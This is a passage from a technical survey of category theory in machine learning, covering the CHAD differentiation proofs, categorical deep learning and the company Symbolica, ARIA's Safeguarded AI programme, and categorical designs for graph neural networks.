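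Vákár and Smeding treat the programming language as a category. Its objects are types and its arrows are programs, and two programs count as the same arrow if standard rules for simplifying code make them equal. As with string diagrams, choosing a meaning for each basic operation determines the whole functor. In the target category, the objects are pairs of values and gradients, and the arrows are in effect lenses whose backward map is linear in the gradient. They prove that exactly one structure-preserving functor, reverse-mode CHAD, sends every basic operation to its transposed derivative.

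The structure it must preserve includes function types. In a cartesian closed category, any two objects A and B have a third object that represents the functions from A to B. The programming language has this property, and Vákár and Smeding prove that the target category has it too, given a suitable target language. From this they derive how to handle a function in the backward pass, which calculus does not define. Each function returns its result together with a map that sends gradients back to its argument. The gradient of the function itself is a list of its calls that pairs each argument with the gradient that came back for that call.

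The earlier example shows this when it is rewritten as h(x + y), where h(u) = u·x. The function h takes u as its argument but also uses x from the surrounding program. In the forward pass, h(5) returns 10. In the backward pass, the argument gets a gradient of 2, which the sum passes back to x and y as (2, 2). The log has a single entry, the argument 5 with a gradient of 1. Replaying this entry through the body of h gives x a further gradient of 5, so the total is again (7, 2).

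### The correctness theorem

The theorem applies to any well-typed program whose inputs and outputs are arrays of real numbers or tuples of such arrays, even if the program uses functions as arguments internally. For every input, the transformed program returns the original program's output and the correct transposed derivative.

Vákár and Smeding work out the details for a language with fixed-size arrays, tuples, functions and a set of basic operations, plus "map", which applies a function to every element of an array. The language has no loops, branches or recursive data types. Every basic operation must be differentiable, which excludes max(0, x), a common activation function, because it has no derivative at 0. The theorem concerns exact real numbers, so it does not cover computer rounding errors.

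One would normally prove such a theorem by induction, checking that each way of building a program preserves correctness. The difficulty is that some parts of a program are functions of functions, for which there is no standard derivative to check against. Vákár and Smeding use a technique called logical relations, which replaces "has the correct derivative" with a condition that makes sense for every type:

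- For arrays of numbers, a function f is related to g if f is differentiable and g computes both f and its derivative.
- For tuples, the components must be related.
- For functions, related inputs must lead to related outputs.

Induction then shows that every program satisfies its condition. For a program with numerical inputs and outputs, the condition implies that the derivative is correct.

The categorical version of this argument is called gluing. One builds a category in which each object consists of two things and a relation between them, and checks that this category also has tuples and function types. Because the language is freely generated, a functor from it to the new category automatically exists, and this replaces the induction. *Data Provenance as Automatic Differentiation* (2025), which adapts similar mathematics to track how a program's outputs depend on its inputs, describes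 the CHAD proofs as custom arguments of this kind. It uses a general theorem that Marcelo Fiore and Alex Simpson published in 1999 for part of its own proof.

Later work extended the theorem to more features of real programs. In *CHAD for Expressive Total Languages* (2021), Lucatelli Nunes and Vákár added either-or types, lists, trees and infinite streams, but still required every program to terminate. Their 2025 paper with Gordon Plotkin on iterative CHAD added while-loops and operations that are undefined for some inputs. The transformed program is defined for exactly the same inputs as the original and gives the correct derivative for all of them. However, this version does not allow functions to be passed as arguments.

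Lucatelli Nunes and Vákár also proved a different method correct for a language that allows both general recursion and functions as arguments. The method uses dual numbers, which attach derivative information to each number instead of to the program as a whole. Lucatelli Nunes lists extending CHAD to such a language as future work.

The functor laws can fail in the simplified version of CHAD that computers run. The theory uses types that depend on values, which most high-performance array languages lack. In a 2026 follow-up, Lucatelli Nunes, Diogo Simm and Vákár used ordinary types instead. The resulting transformation preserves composition but not always identity arrows, so it is not a functor. They recover a functor by moving to a larger category.

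### Making it fast

A correct derivative program can still be too slow to use. The usual standard for reverse mode is that computing a gradient should take at most a constant multiple of the original program's running time. Smeding and Vákár (2023), in *Efficient CHAD*, found that neither basic CHAD nor Elliott's original version meets this standard.

The (5, 0) in the worked example shows one reason. Each time the program uses a variable, the backward pass creates a list with an entry for every variable, nearly all of them zero. This is very wasteful when there are thousands of variables, though it hardly matters with two. Smeding and Vákár store only the non-zero parts. Instead of repeatedly merging lists, they add each contribution to a single running total in an array that the program can overwrite.

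For a program with n input variables, they prove that the cost of the gradient is at most

5 + 34 × (cost of the original program) + 4n + (size of the incoming gradient).

When the output is a single number, as for a loss, the last term is 1. The proof has to account for the time spent adding gradients, which can be large structures. Adding two gradients takes time only where they overlap, and the program has already spent time building both. Smeding and Vákár count the addition as part of that earlier work, which is valid because the program never uses those two gradients again. They checked the proof in Agda, a programming language that can verify proofs.

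The formal proof covers numbers, tuples and either-or types, but not arrays or functions. Smeding and Vákár argue that the same reasoning should work for arrays, but leave a full proof to future work. They also warn against reading too much into the 34, because their cost model counts multiplying two numbers and allocating a fixed amount of memory as the same amount of work. They support their efficiency claim with this proof instead of timings against PyTorch or JAX, so it provides little evidence about actual speed.

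Passing functions as arguments causes a more serious problem. In the h(u) = u·x example, the backward pass goes through the body of h twice, once for the argument u and once for the outside variable x. If h called another such function, the backward pass would go through that function's body four times. With n nested functions, the original program takes a number of steps proportional to n, while the derivative takes a number proportional to 2ⁿ, which is about a billion when n is 30.

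Closure conversion, a standard compiler technique, solves this problem. It turns outside variables into explicit inputs, so h(u) becomes h(x, u), and a single backward pass gives both gradients. Pearlmutter and Siskind had already used the idea in 2008.

Elliott wanted to avoid overwriting memory, partly because it makes parallel execution difficult, but the efficient version of CHAD does overwrite memory. Smeding and Vákár respond that their program only adds to the stored values. Since the order of additions doesn't matter, independent parts of the program can still run in parallel.

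### Whether category theory was needed

The correctness theorem is a guarantee in the sense defined earlier and applies to a whole class of programs. Category theory also helped to find the algorithm, because the definition of a gradient for functions came from asking what function types look like in the target category. Category theory contributed much less to the efficiency result. Smeding and Vákár describe their optimisations as well known, and they prove the result by counting operations step by step.

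The correctness proof does not strictly require category theory either. Vákár and Smeding also present it in terms of ordinary sets and functions, to reach more readers. They comment that the relations look unusual in this form, and that the argument is standard only from the categorical point of view. So the proof works without categories once someone has found the right definitions, but it is less clear that anyone would have found them as easily without category theory. In 2019, Dimitrios Vytiniotis and four co-authors had proposed two ways to extend Elliott's method to handle functions as arguments, without establishing whether they were correct. Marie Kerjean and Pierre-Marie Pédrot later pointed out that CHAD closely resembles a variant of the Dialectica interpretation, a construction from logic, which suggests another possible route to the definitions.

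Smeding and Vákár also cite proofs for other algorithms. Faustyna Krawiec and five co-authors (2022) developed a provably correct and efficient dual-numbers method for programs with functions as arguments, and Paulo Emílio de Vilhena and François Pottier (2021) verified a small reverse-mode library in the proof assistant Coq. Category theorists were therefore not alone in pursuing such guarantees, though these results concern different transformations.

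TensorFlow and PyTorch are older than Elliott's paper, so it cannot have shaped their original designs. Smeding and Vákár note that these frameworks and JAX typically differentiate array programs that don't pass functions as arguments, which avoids the hardest problem CHAD addresses. CHAD has a reference implementation in Haskell, and Lucatelli Nunes still counts efficiency and parallelism among the open practical problems.

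## Categorical deep learning and the company built on it

Backpropagation and automatic differentiation both start from an existing architecture, in which someone has already decided how the layers fit together and which of them share weights. *Position: Categorical Deep Learning is an Algebraic Theory of All Architectures* (Gavranović, Lessard and colleagues, 2024) proposed a theory of how to make those decisions. Its six authors came from the start-up Symbolica, Google DeepMind and the universities of Edinburgh and Cambridge.

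Gavranović and colleagues see a gap between two ways of describing a neural network. Researchers in geometric deep learning state the constraints a network should satisfy, such as equivariance to rotation, and then look for layers that satisfy them. Programmers who use PyTorch or JAX list the operations the network performs. It can be hard to find an implementation that meets a given constraint, and just as hard to tell from the code which constraints a network meets. Geometric deep learning also depends on groups, whose transformations are all reversible, while many algorithms discard information. A route planner, for example, keeps the shortest path it has found and discards the others. Gavranović and colleagues want a single theory that connects constraints to code and also works for irreversible operations.

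### Monads, algebras and equivariance

A monad on a category consists of a functor M from the category to itself and two natural transformations. The unit η gives an arrow from each object X to M(X), and the multiplication μ flattens M(M(X)) to M(X). Flattening three layers of M to one must give the same result whichever two are flattened first, and adding a layer with η and then flattening must change nothing.

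For a group G, M(X) is the set of pairs (g, x), where g is a transformation in G and x is an element of X. One can think of the pair as a pending instruction to apply g to x. The unit sends x to (e, x), where e is the transformation that does nothing. The multiplication combines two pending instructions, (g, (h, x)), into one, (gh, x).

An algebra for a monad consists of an object A and an arrow a from M(A) to A that carries out the instructions and is compatible with η and μ. For the group monad, compatibility means that e leaves every element unchanged and that applying h and then g is the same as applying gh. An algebra for this monad is therefore exactly an action of the group, such as the shifts acting on the ring of three pixels.

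An algebra homomorphism from (A, a) to (B, b) is an arrow f from A to B such that

f∘a = b∘M(f).

For the group monad, M(f) sends (g, x) to (g, f(x)), so the equation becomes f(g·x) = g·f(x), which is equivariance. For linear layers on the ring of pixels, this is the same matrix equation as before.

If the group leaves every element of B unchanged, the equation becomes f(g·x) = f(x), so transforming the input has no effect on the output. For example, a linear layer on a two-pixel image might have outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and w₃x₁ + w₄x₂. If swapping the pixels must not affect the outputs, then w₁ = w₂ and w₃ = w₄, so the layer depends only on the sum x₁ + x₂. Gavranović and colleagues add in their appendix that the two outputs must be equal, but this is a slip, because w₁ and w₃ can differ.

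For groups, this is a reformulation. Gavranović and colleagues point out that these homomorphisms are the same as natural transformations, which Pim de Haan and colleagues had already used to define equivariance in 2020.

### Recursion over lists and trees

Monads become more useful when they don't come from a group. The simplest example is lists, which need only a functor. Let A be a set of items, such as numbers or words, and let F(X) = 1 + A × X. An element of F(X) is either a marker meaning "empty" or a pair of an item and an element of X. An algebra for a functor F is any arrow from F(X) to X, with no equations to satisfy. For this F, an algebra consists of a starting value r₀ in X and a function r₁ that combines an item with an element of X to give another element of X.

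Lists themselves form such an algebra, with the empty list as the starting value and "put this item at the front" as the combining function. A homomorphism f from lists to another algebra must satisfy

f(empty) = r₀ and f(a followed by t) = r₁(a, f(t)).

Programmers call such a function a fold. If r₀ = 0 and r₁ adds its two inputs, the fold computes the sum of a list. If r₁ instead ignores the item and adds 1 to its other input, the fold computes the list's length. For any choice of r₀ and r₁, exactly one function satisfies the equations.

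Gavranović and colleagues describe these equations as generalised equivariance. Adding an item to the front of the input list changes the output in a predictable way, just as shifting an image does. But a group can't describe this operation, because group operations must be reversible. Adding an item is not reversible on the set of all lists, since it never produces the empty list.

The equations are also a working program, since each one gives the output for a longer list in terms of the output for a shorter one. This example best supports their claim to connect constraints with implementations. With groups, someone still has to solve the constraint to find the layers.

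Other functors give other kinds of recursion. For binary trees with items at the leaves, F(X) = A + X², and a fold combines the results for the two branches at every fork. Reversing the arrows gives coalgebras, which describe processes that may never stop. One example is a Mealy machine, which takes an input and returns an output and its next state.

| Structure | Functor or monad | Networks recovered |
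|---|---|---|
| Group action | G × X | Convolutional, spherical and graph networks |
| List | 1 + A × X | Recurrent network that reads a sequence |
| Binary tree | A + X² | Recursive network |
| Stream of outputs in O | O × X | Recurrent network that generates a sequence |
| Mealy machine with inputs in I | functions from I to O × X | Recurrent network that reads and writes at each step |

### A recurrent network as a fold

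A recurrent network processes a sequence one item at a time and keeps a running summary called the hidden state. At every step, it applies the same small network, called the cell, to the next item and the current state. This is a fold with the cell as r₁, except that the cell has parameters and is usually non-linear.

Gavranović and colleagues therefore work in Para, where each arrow includes its parameters. A cell with parameters in P and hidden states in S is an algebra for the list functor in Para. It consists of an initial state, which may depend on the parameters, and a function from P × A × S to S.

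For example, let the cell compute max(0, a + ps) from an item a, a state s and a single weight p, and let the initial state be 0. With p = 0.5, the fold processes the list (4, 2, 8) as follows:

1. The empty list gives 0.
2. The list (8) gives max(0, 8 + 0.5 × 0) = 8.
3. The list (2, 8) gives max(0, 2 + 0.5 × 8) = 6.
4. The list (4, 2, 8) gives max(0, 4 + 0.5 × 6) = 7.

The fold works from the end of the list to the front, so a network that reads from left to right is a fold over the reversed list.

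Weight sharing appears when one checks the homomorphism equation. One side runs the fold on the tail (2, 8) with parameter p, then applies the cell to the result and the item 4 with a separate parameter q. With p = 0.5, this gives max(0, 4 + 6q). The other side runs the fold on the whole list with the single parameter p, which gives 7 for the same p. The two sides are different arrows in Para because the first has two parameters and the second has one, but the copying map p ↦ (p, p) turns the first into the second.

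This is possible because Para is a 2-category, which has arrows between arrows as well as arrows between objects. In Para, the arrows between arrows are reparametrisations. A square of arrows commutes laxly if an arrow between arrows leads from one path to the other, even if the paths are not equal. The copying map makes the fold equation commute laxly, and applying it at each item in the list gives every step the same weight.

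Gavranović and colleagues also prove a general theorem about weight sharing. If a suitable monad has a lax algebra in Para, the parameters of that algebra form a comonoid. A comonoid is an object with a map that copies it and a map that discards it. Discarding either copy must leave the original, and duplicating either copy to make a third must give the same result.

For ordinary parameters, this theorem allows only one copying map, which sends p to (p, p). If the map sends p to (u, v), then discarding v must leave p, so u = p, and likewise v = p. The theorem thus confirms that the usual way of sharing weights is correct, but it doesn't provide an alternative. It could be more informative where copying is not automatic, such as in quantum computing.

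The general step from a cell to a full network remains unproved. For the ordinary functors above, repeating the functor until it stabilises gives a monad with the same algebras. Gavranović and colleagues only conjecture the corresponding equivalence for parametrised networks. They check separately that the weights are shared correctly when particular kinds of cell, such as the list and tree cells, are repeated.

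### The claim to cover all architectures

The title is true in a trivial sense, because every function is equivariant to the group containing only the identity transformation, so every network layer is an algebra homomorphism for some monad. A useful theory has to start from the structure of a problem and use it to narrow down the possible networks.

By that standard, the theory does well with recurrent and recursive networks, because the shape of a list or tree determines how the cells connect, but less well with transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. For transformers, Gavranović and colleagues rely on geometric deep learning, which treats self-attention as a function that is equivariant to reordering its inputs. But many other functions have this property, including one that adds the average of all the inputs to each input, so it does not explain why attention compares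 inputs in pairs, or why transformers add residual connections and normalisation.

The theory also does little to specify what goes inside a cell. A plain recurrent network and a long short-term memory network (LSTM) are both folds, but the LSTM has extra gates that help it learn from events many steps back. Engineers added those gates because plain recurrent networks were hard to train. The theory doesn't cover training, the amount of data or the size of the model, yet these often decide which architecture people use. A general recurrent network has to compute its states one after another, while a transformer can process a whole training sequence at once, which is a large part of why transformers replaced recurrent networks in language modelling.

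The networks in the table all existed before the paper, and Gavranović and colleagues report no experiments. They hope the theory will lead to new designs. Their suggestions include networks that can learn only well-typed functions, a principled account of non-linear layers, and eventually AI whose reasoning people can verify.

In another Zulip thread, *Discussion*, Kimmey (2024) asked what category theorists thought of the work. Baez replied that the paper was a sketch of a plan and "not a recipe for machine learning". He expected the team to need at least a year or two to get commercially applicable results.

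The paper therefore mainly reformulates existing ideas and adds a small guarantee about weight sharing. It partly fails the counterfactual test, since Gavranović and colleagues credit Chris Olah with first conjecturing the link between networks and folds in 2015, in terms of functional programming. Category theory did put folds and equivariance under one definition, which functional programming alone had not done.

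### Follow-up work in 2025 and 2026

*Categorical Equivariant Deep Learning* provides the clearest new guarantee, a universal approximation theorem. Yoshihiro Maruyama proves that networks of finite depth, built from his generalised equivariant layers, can approximate any continuous equivariant transformation arbitrarily closely. The theorem applies to ordered sets and graphs as well as groups. Like other such theorems, it shows that a good network exists but not that training will find it. Maruyama works with natural transformations, so the result supports the broader programme more than it supports the use of monads.

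Others have pursued the link with logic. *Categorical Construction of Logically Verifiable Neural Architectures* (2025) uses Para to turn logical theories into network architectures. *From Categorized Neural Architectures to Subexponential Proof Theory* (Ramírez Ovalle, 2026) does the reverse and extracts a logic from an architecture. Each input has a label that determines whether the network may copy or discard it, and these permissions become rules of proof. Ramírez Ovalle proves that the logic is sound, meaning that every proof corresponds to a diagram the architecture permits. The logic covers only this handling of inputs, and Ramírez Ovalle cautions that it is not a logic of full transformers.

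*Functorial Neural Architectures from Higher Inductive Types* (2026) uses Para to build networks that draw loops in a space. Each basic loop has its own parametrised function, which outputs a list of points. To draw a route made of several basic loops, the network joins their lists end to end, so the output for a combined route is the combination of the separate outputs, whatever the parameters are. The paper provides an implemented example of an architecture specified by a functor.

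The ideas have also spread to neighbouring work. *Categorification of Chemical Reactions* (2026) uses comonoids to record which weights a network shares, and *Weaves, Wires, and Morphisms* (2026) develops a different categorical description of deep learning models, with software. At ICML 2026, Mahadevan presented a separate categorical programme in *Unifying Attention and Diffusion with Kan Extension Transformers*. The most persuasive evidence for the position paper would be a network derived from a monad that beats a standard network on the same data, but the follow-up work has mostly produced theorems and constructions.

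### Symbolica

George Morgan, a former senior engineer on Tesla's Autopilot, founded Symbolica in 2022 because he doubted that making deep learning models ever larger would solve every problem. The investor Vinod Khosla provided $2 million in seed money.

Accounts differ on what this money was for. Goldman (2024), in *Vinod Khosla is betting on a former Tesla autopilot engineer*, reports that Morgan was to show that category theory could give AI models the ability to reason. But Lessard and Gavranović, then Symbolica's research leads, wrote in 2024 that the original plan was to make learning more efficient through hypergraph rewriting, which repeatedly replaces parts of a network-like structure in which one link can join many points. They said this approach was "eventually shown unviable", and that the company had turned to categorical deep learning about five months before they wrote, when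 Gavranović had just finished his doctorate on the subject. Their account is more reliable because they led the research.

In April 2024, Symbolica announced that it had raised $33 million. According to VentureBeat, this total includes the seed money, which is consistent with the $31 million that Lessard and Gavranović give for the new round. Lessard and Gavranović attribute the investment partly to progress on the theory and partly to a separate team's work on a model that processed text differently from GPT-style models.

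Morgan told Goldman that Symbolica would build "an entire class of models that outperform the transformer". He told VentureBeat that describing architectures formally was a "one-way ticket to interpretability", and that models with built-in reasoning would need much less data. The position paper supports none of these claims with experiments. Khosla admitted to Goldman that he did not understand the paper, but took the interest of very smart people as a sign that the idea was important.

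The partnership between Morgan and the category theorists did not last. Baez (2025) writes in *Category Theorists in AI* that Symbolica hired several prominent ones, including Dominic Verity and Neil Ghani, but Morgan was never fully convinced and still wanted to pursue hypergraphs. According to Baez, after continued disagreements Morgan fired some of them and another resigned. Baez does not name his sources, though he says many category theorists working in AI are his friends. He adds that nondisclosure agreements prevent those who left from discussing the events publicly, so outsiders have only one side's account.

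Symbolica's main results in 2026 came from Agentica, a framework for building agents on top of other companies' language models. *SotA ARC-AGI-2 Results with REPL Agents* (2026) describes an agent for ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of puzzles in which the solver has to work out a rule from a few examples. The agent, written in 350 lines of Python, lets a language model write and run code in a session that keeps earlier results, test possible rules against the examples, and pass parts of the problem to other agents. The table gives the scores Symbolica published in February for the public evaluation set.

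| Language model | Score alone | Score with Agentica | Cost per puzzle, alone | Cost per puzzle, with Agentica |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.03% | 85.28% | $3.81 | $6.94 |
| GPT 5.2 | 59.81% | 70.27% | $2.05 | $5.03 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 28.15% | 49.58% | $1.37 | $10.40 |

The 59.81% for GPT 5.2 covers 107 of the 120 puzzles. GPT 5.2 scored 53.33% on the full set, so Agentica's improvement was about 17 percentage points rather than 10. Opus 4.6 scored 79.03% without Agentica, so most of the 85.28% comes from the language model.

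In March, Symbolica tested its agent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive games with no stated goals. Symbolica's *From 0% to 36% on Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives an unverified score of 36.08% on the public set, using Opus 4.6. The agent completed 113 of 182 levels for $1,005, while Opus 4.6 alone scored about 0.25% for $8,900. Here, nearly all of the improvement comes from the agent framework. Others soon did better. Bedi (2026), in *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set*, describes an agent built on GPT-5.6 that completed every level in August.

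These are useful engineering results, but they don't depend on monads or Para. Symbolica traces the method to agents that act by writing code and to Recursive Language Models, a way for models to call one another. Symbolica's homepage, *Intelligence, Redefined*, links Agentica to category theory through "types and composition", but almost every modern programming language has both. Other teams reached similar designs. ARC Prize (2026), the organisation behind the benchmark, gave first place in its June competition round to Tufa Labs for a small language model that plays the games by writing and running Python in a live session.

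Symbolica says it is still working on its original goal. Its page *Neural + Symbolic* describes a "proprietary non-LLM categorical architecture" for program synthesis, the generation of programs that meet a specification. The company says that it has not solved the general problem and that "success is not guaranteed", and it presents Agentica as a first step. The page gives no benchmark scores for the architecture.

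The models in these tests were ordinary transformers from Anthropic and OpenAI, so the scores are not evidence that the theory produces better models. They are not evidence against the theory either, since a company can change direction because of internal disputes or commercial pressure before it has tested an idea properly. But Morgan promised to outperform the transformer more than two years ago, Baez's estimate of a year or two has passed, and the continued lack of published results for a categorical architecture is a modest reason for doubt.

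### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

Many category theorists have instead found funding through Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It originally aimed to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would use mathematical models of the world and proofs to limit the risks from other AI agents. According to Baez, its grants supported a new UK branch of the Topos Institute, the Glasgow Lab for AI Verification, and research on string diagrams for probabilistic processes, among other projects. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025) announced that the programme would not fund a planned team to develop specialised machine learning systems. David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained that general-purpose models were improving faster than he had expected and would probably acquire many of the necessary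 skills anyway. The revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), by the new director, Ammann, moves the £18 million set aside for that work to open-source tools that help AI agents produce formally verified software and models. Category theory is central to this plan. Ammann calls "categorical and diagrammatic foundations" the programme's bet for a common modelling language, in which people could combine electronic circuits, Petri nets (diagrams of how processes use and produce resources) and other kinds of model. The language is meant to describe the systems that AI agents work on, and it treats a neural network as one more continuous function. The programme is due to end in late 2027, and its first applications will be in cybersecurity.

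## Graph neural networks designed from naturality, spans and sheaves

Graph researchers have gone further than the position paper by using categorical ideas to design specific networks and testing them against competing ones.

A graph consists of nodes and the edges between them, such as atoms and the chemical bonds that join them. A graph neural network stores a list of numbers, called features, at each node and updates them by message passing. In each layer, the new features of a node u are

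φ(x_u, ⊕ ψ(x_u, x_v)).

Here x_u holds the current features of u, and x_v those of a neighbour v. The function ψ computes the message from v, ⊕ combines the messages from all the neighbours in a way that doesn't depend on their order, such as adding them or taking the maximum, and φ computes the new features of u. A simple and common design, the graph convolutional network (GCN), roughly averages the neighbours' features and applies the same weights at every node.

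### Natural graph networks

To store a graph, a computer has to number its nodes, but the numbering is arbitrary and should not affect the network's output. The usual way to ensure this is to make the network equivariant to every permutation of the node numbers. *Natural Graph Networks* (de Haan, Cohen and Welling, 2020) showed that a weaker condition, naturality, is enough.

They define a category whose objects are numbered graphs and whose arrows are renumberings that preserve the edges. A functor ρ assigns a space of features to each graph, and a rearrangement of those features to each renumbering. A layer is a natural transformation from ρ to another such functor ρ′. It supplies a map K_G for every graph G, and for every renumbering φ from G to H these maps must satisfy

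ρ′(φ)∘K_G = K_H∘ρ(φ).

The condition links K_G and K_H only if G and H are the same graph with its nodes numbered differently. Graphs with different structures can therefore have separate weights, and the layer for a single graph only has to respect that graph's symmetries. An equivariant network, by contrast, applies one function to all graphs with n nodes and receives the edges as part of its input.

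Suppose three nodes form a row and each has one feature, so that a linear layer is a 3 by 3 matrix. Equivariance to all six permutations leaves only two free numbers, one for a node's effect on itself and one for its effect on any other node. But the row's only symmetries are the identity and the swap of its two ends, so naturality leaves five free numbers, and the layer can treat the middle node differently from the ends. In a triangle, all six permutations are symmetries, so naturality also leaves two free numbers.

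Layers that process a whole graph need a lot of computation when the graph is large, so de Haan and colleagues also define a local version that passes messages along edges. The map that computes a message depends on the edge's neighbourhood, which consists of the nodes within one step of either end and the edges among them. Two edges have to share weights only if their neighbourhoods match. The main theorem is that if the message maps are natural on these neighbourhoods, adding up the messages at each node gives a natural layer for the whole graph. The proof uses the fact that renumbering the graph also renumbers each neighbourhood.

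In an irregular graph, such as a social network, few neighbourhoods match exactly, so edges would share almost no weights and the network would learn poorly. The practical version, GCN², avoids this by computing each edge's message with a small GCN, shared by all edges, that runs on the edge's neighbourhood. The layer is still natural.

The experiments gave mixed results:

- On handwritten digits projected onto an icosahedron, a natural network reached 98.82% accuracy and a GCN 96.17%, although the GCN's layers were six times as wide. Both scores stayed the same when the researchers rotated or reflected the icosahedron.
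- On 15 highly uniform graphs with 25 nodes each, no two of them the same, GCN² told every pair apart, while a GCN told none apart. Both networks had random weights, so this tests what they can express, not what they learn.
- On seven standard datasets of molecules, proteins and film collaborations, GCN² came first once, second four times, fifth once and eleventh once. Its single first place was by 83.00% to 82.23%, a difference smaller than the variation between test runs.

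GCN² is a new algorithm, and the theorem about neighbourhoods provides a new guarantee. Category theory had a clear role because the symmetries vary from edge to edge. But Risi Kondor and colleagues had already built local equivariant networks from permutation groups in 2018. De Haan and colleagues show that these earlier networks are a special case of their own in which the weights are more tightly restricted. Their paper uses category theory explicitly in only one section and explains the construction without it elsewhere. Relaxing equivariance may well have been harder to think of without naturality, but the result is easy to state in ordinary algebra.

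### Dynamic programming as a span

Some researchers train graph networks to carry out classical algorithms. In 2019, Keyulu Xu and colleagues proposed that a network needs fewer examples to learn an algorithm if its parts correspond to the algorithm's subroutines, a property they called algorithmic alignment. They suggested that graph networks align with dynamic programming, which solves a problem by combining the answers to smaller problems, but worked out only one example. Dudzik and Veličković looked for a general account of this alignment in *Graph Neural Networks are Dynamic Programmers* (2022).

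The example was Bellman-Ford, which finds the shortest distance d_u from a starting point to every node u. It begins with 0 at the starting point and infinity everywhere else, then repeatedly applies the rule

d_u ← min(d_u, min over neighbours v of (d_v + length of the edge from v to u)).

For example, suppose u has not been reached yet and has two neighbours, at distances 3 and 5, with edges of length 4 and 1 leading to u. The two routes have lengths 7 and 6, so d_u becomes 6. This looks like message passing, except that Bellman-Ford adds and takes minimums where a neural network multiplies and adds.

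Dudzik and Veličković separate the routing of the data from the arithmetic. They describe the routing with a diagram of finite sets and functions, which they call a polynomial span:

inputs ← arguments → messages → outputs

The left arrow maps each argument to the input it copies, the next arrow maps each argument to the message that uses it, and the last arrow maps each message to the output that receives it. To run the diagram, one copies the inputs, combines the arguments of each message with an operation ⊗, and combines the messages for each output with an operation ⊕. For Bellman-Ford, ⊗ is addition and ⊕ is the minimum. For a graph network, ⊗ is multiplication and ⊕ is addition, and a small neural network also processes each message.

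As a theory, this is a reformulation with gaps. Crescenzi notes that the common structure is shown through examples rather than a full formal proof, and Dudzik and Veličković only conjecture the link to polynomial functors, an established concept in category theory.

The diagram did suggest a new architecture. Some algorithms compute a value for every pair of nodes. Floyd-Warshall, for example, finds the shortest distance between each pair by checking whether a route through some third node is shorter. A common type of graph network computes one message for each pair and uses it to update both a node and an edge. This is not a valid span, because a function can send each message to only one output. Dudzik and Veličković therefore added a message for every triple of nodes, and updated each pair by combining its messages over all choices of the third node.

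They tested this change on CLRS, a benchmark in which networks learn to imitate algorithms from a standard textbook and are tested on unfamiliar kinds of input, such as larger inputs. The table gives test scores for the larger of two network sizes.

| Algorithm | Messages for pairs | Messages for triples as well |
|---|---|---|
| Dijkstra | 59.58% | 68.53% |
| Insertion sort | 15.39% | 24.67% |
| Matrix chain order | 67.64% | 70.79% |
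| Optimal binary search tree | 53.03% | 54.56% |
| Maximum subarray | 8.33% | 9.06% |
| Floyd-Warshall | 7.46% | 9.00% |
| Average | 35.24% | 39.43% |

In a larger test with 27 algorithms and a stronger base network, the average score rose from 35.03% to 39.08% on algorithms that compute values for pairs, and from 35.37% to 36.33% on the others. The theory predicts this pattern. Larger layers do not explain the improvement, since the small network with triples averaged 36.23%, above the large network without them. The triples require much more computation, since a graph with 50 nodes has 125,000 triples but only 2,500 pairs. The score on Floyd-Warshall, the clearest case for the design, was still only 9%.

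The new architecture is useful, and Borja Ibarz and colleagues, including Dudzik and Veličković, used triples in a network that learned many CLRS algorithms at once. But it does badly on the counterfactual test, because the rule for Floyd-Warshall already involves three nodes and a programmer could have derived the design from it. Haggai Maron and colleagues had also published a graph network in 2019 that combines pairs through a third node by multiplying matrices of pair features. An invalid span also doesn't mean that the code is faulty, since Dudzik and Veličković acknowledge that a program can send the same data to two places.

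### Asynchronous updates and cocycles

At most steps of a classical algorithm, only a few nodes have anything new to send, but in a standard graph network every node sends messages in every layer. The network therefore has to learn to leave most nodes unchanged, which is difficult. In *Asynchronous Algorithmic Alignment with Cocycles*, Dudzik, von Glehn and colleagues (2023) looked for networks that would give the same output if the messages arrived one at a time.

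Their theory uses monoids. A monoid is a set with an associative operation and a neutral element, which is the same thing as a category with one object. Suppose a node in state s receives a message m. Its new state is m·s, and it sends out δ_m(s). If it then receives n, the total output should be the same as if it had received the combined message n·m, so

δ_{n·m}(s) = δ_n(m·s) + δ_m(s).

The neutral message must produce no output. Algebraists call a function with these properties a 1-cocycle. Dudzik and colleagues prove that a node's output is independent of how its incoming messages are grouped if and only if δ is a 1-cocycle.

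Carrying in ordinary addition is an example. If the digit is 7, adding 5 gives 12, so the digit becomes 2 and the carry is 1. Adding 9 then gives 11, so the digit becomes 1 and the carry is 1. Adding 14 to the original 7 in one step gives 21, so the digit is also 1 and the carry is 2, the sum of the two earlier carries.

In a graph network, a node sends out its own features. Suppose its value is 3 and it receives 2 and then 5. If it adds them one at a time, it sends out 5 and then 10, and a receiver that adds these gets 15. If it adds both at once, it sends out only 10. With maximums, the node sends out 3 and then 5 if it handles them one at a time, or only 5 if it handles both at once, and a receiver that takes the maximum gets 5 either way. Using the maximum for both ⊕ and φ therefore fits the cocycle condition better. The resulting network is almost exactly PathGNN, which Hao Tang and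 colleagues published in 2020.

A similar condition on ψ lets a node send messages before it has finished updating. To meet this condition, Dudzik and colleagues designed a message function based on matrix multiplication, but replaced multiplication with addition and addition with a smooth approximation of the maximum.

Dudzik and colleagues compared three networks on all 30 CLRS algorithms, averaging over six runs. The network with the new message function, which took the maximum of its messages, did best overall. A network that took the maximum of ordinary messages came second, and one that summed its messages came third. Both networks with maximums did much better than the one with sums on algorithms that can update many nodes at once, such as Bellman-Ford. This advantage is weak evidence for the theory, since researchers already knew that maximums work well in networks that learn to run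 algorithms. The comparison between the two networks with maximums is more informative, but it is not quite even, because the new message function could have an extra linear layer on tasks where this helped.

This work produced a guarantee and a new layer but needed little category theory. The cocycle equation follows in a few lines from the requirement that grouping should not matter. Dudzik and colleagues mention that a monoid is a category with one object, but they do not develop the idea.

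### Cellular sheaves and diffusion

GCNs work best when neighbouring nodes are alike. In a heterophilic graph, edges tend to connect nodes of different classes, so averaging over neighbours can blur the difference between the classes. Many rounds of averaging can also make all the nodes' features nearly identical, which is called oversmoothing. Sheaf neural networks address both problems by changing what counts as agreement between neighbouring nodes' features.

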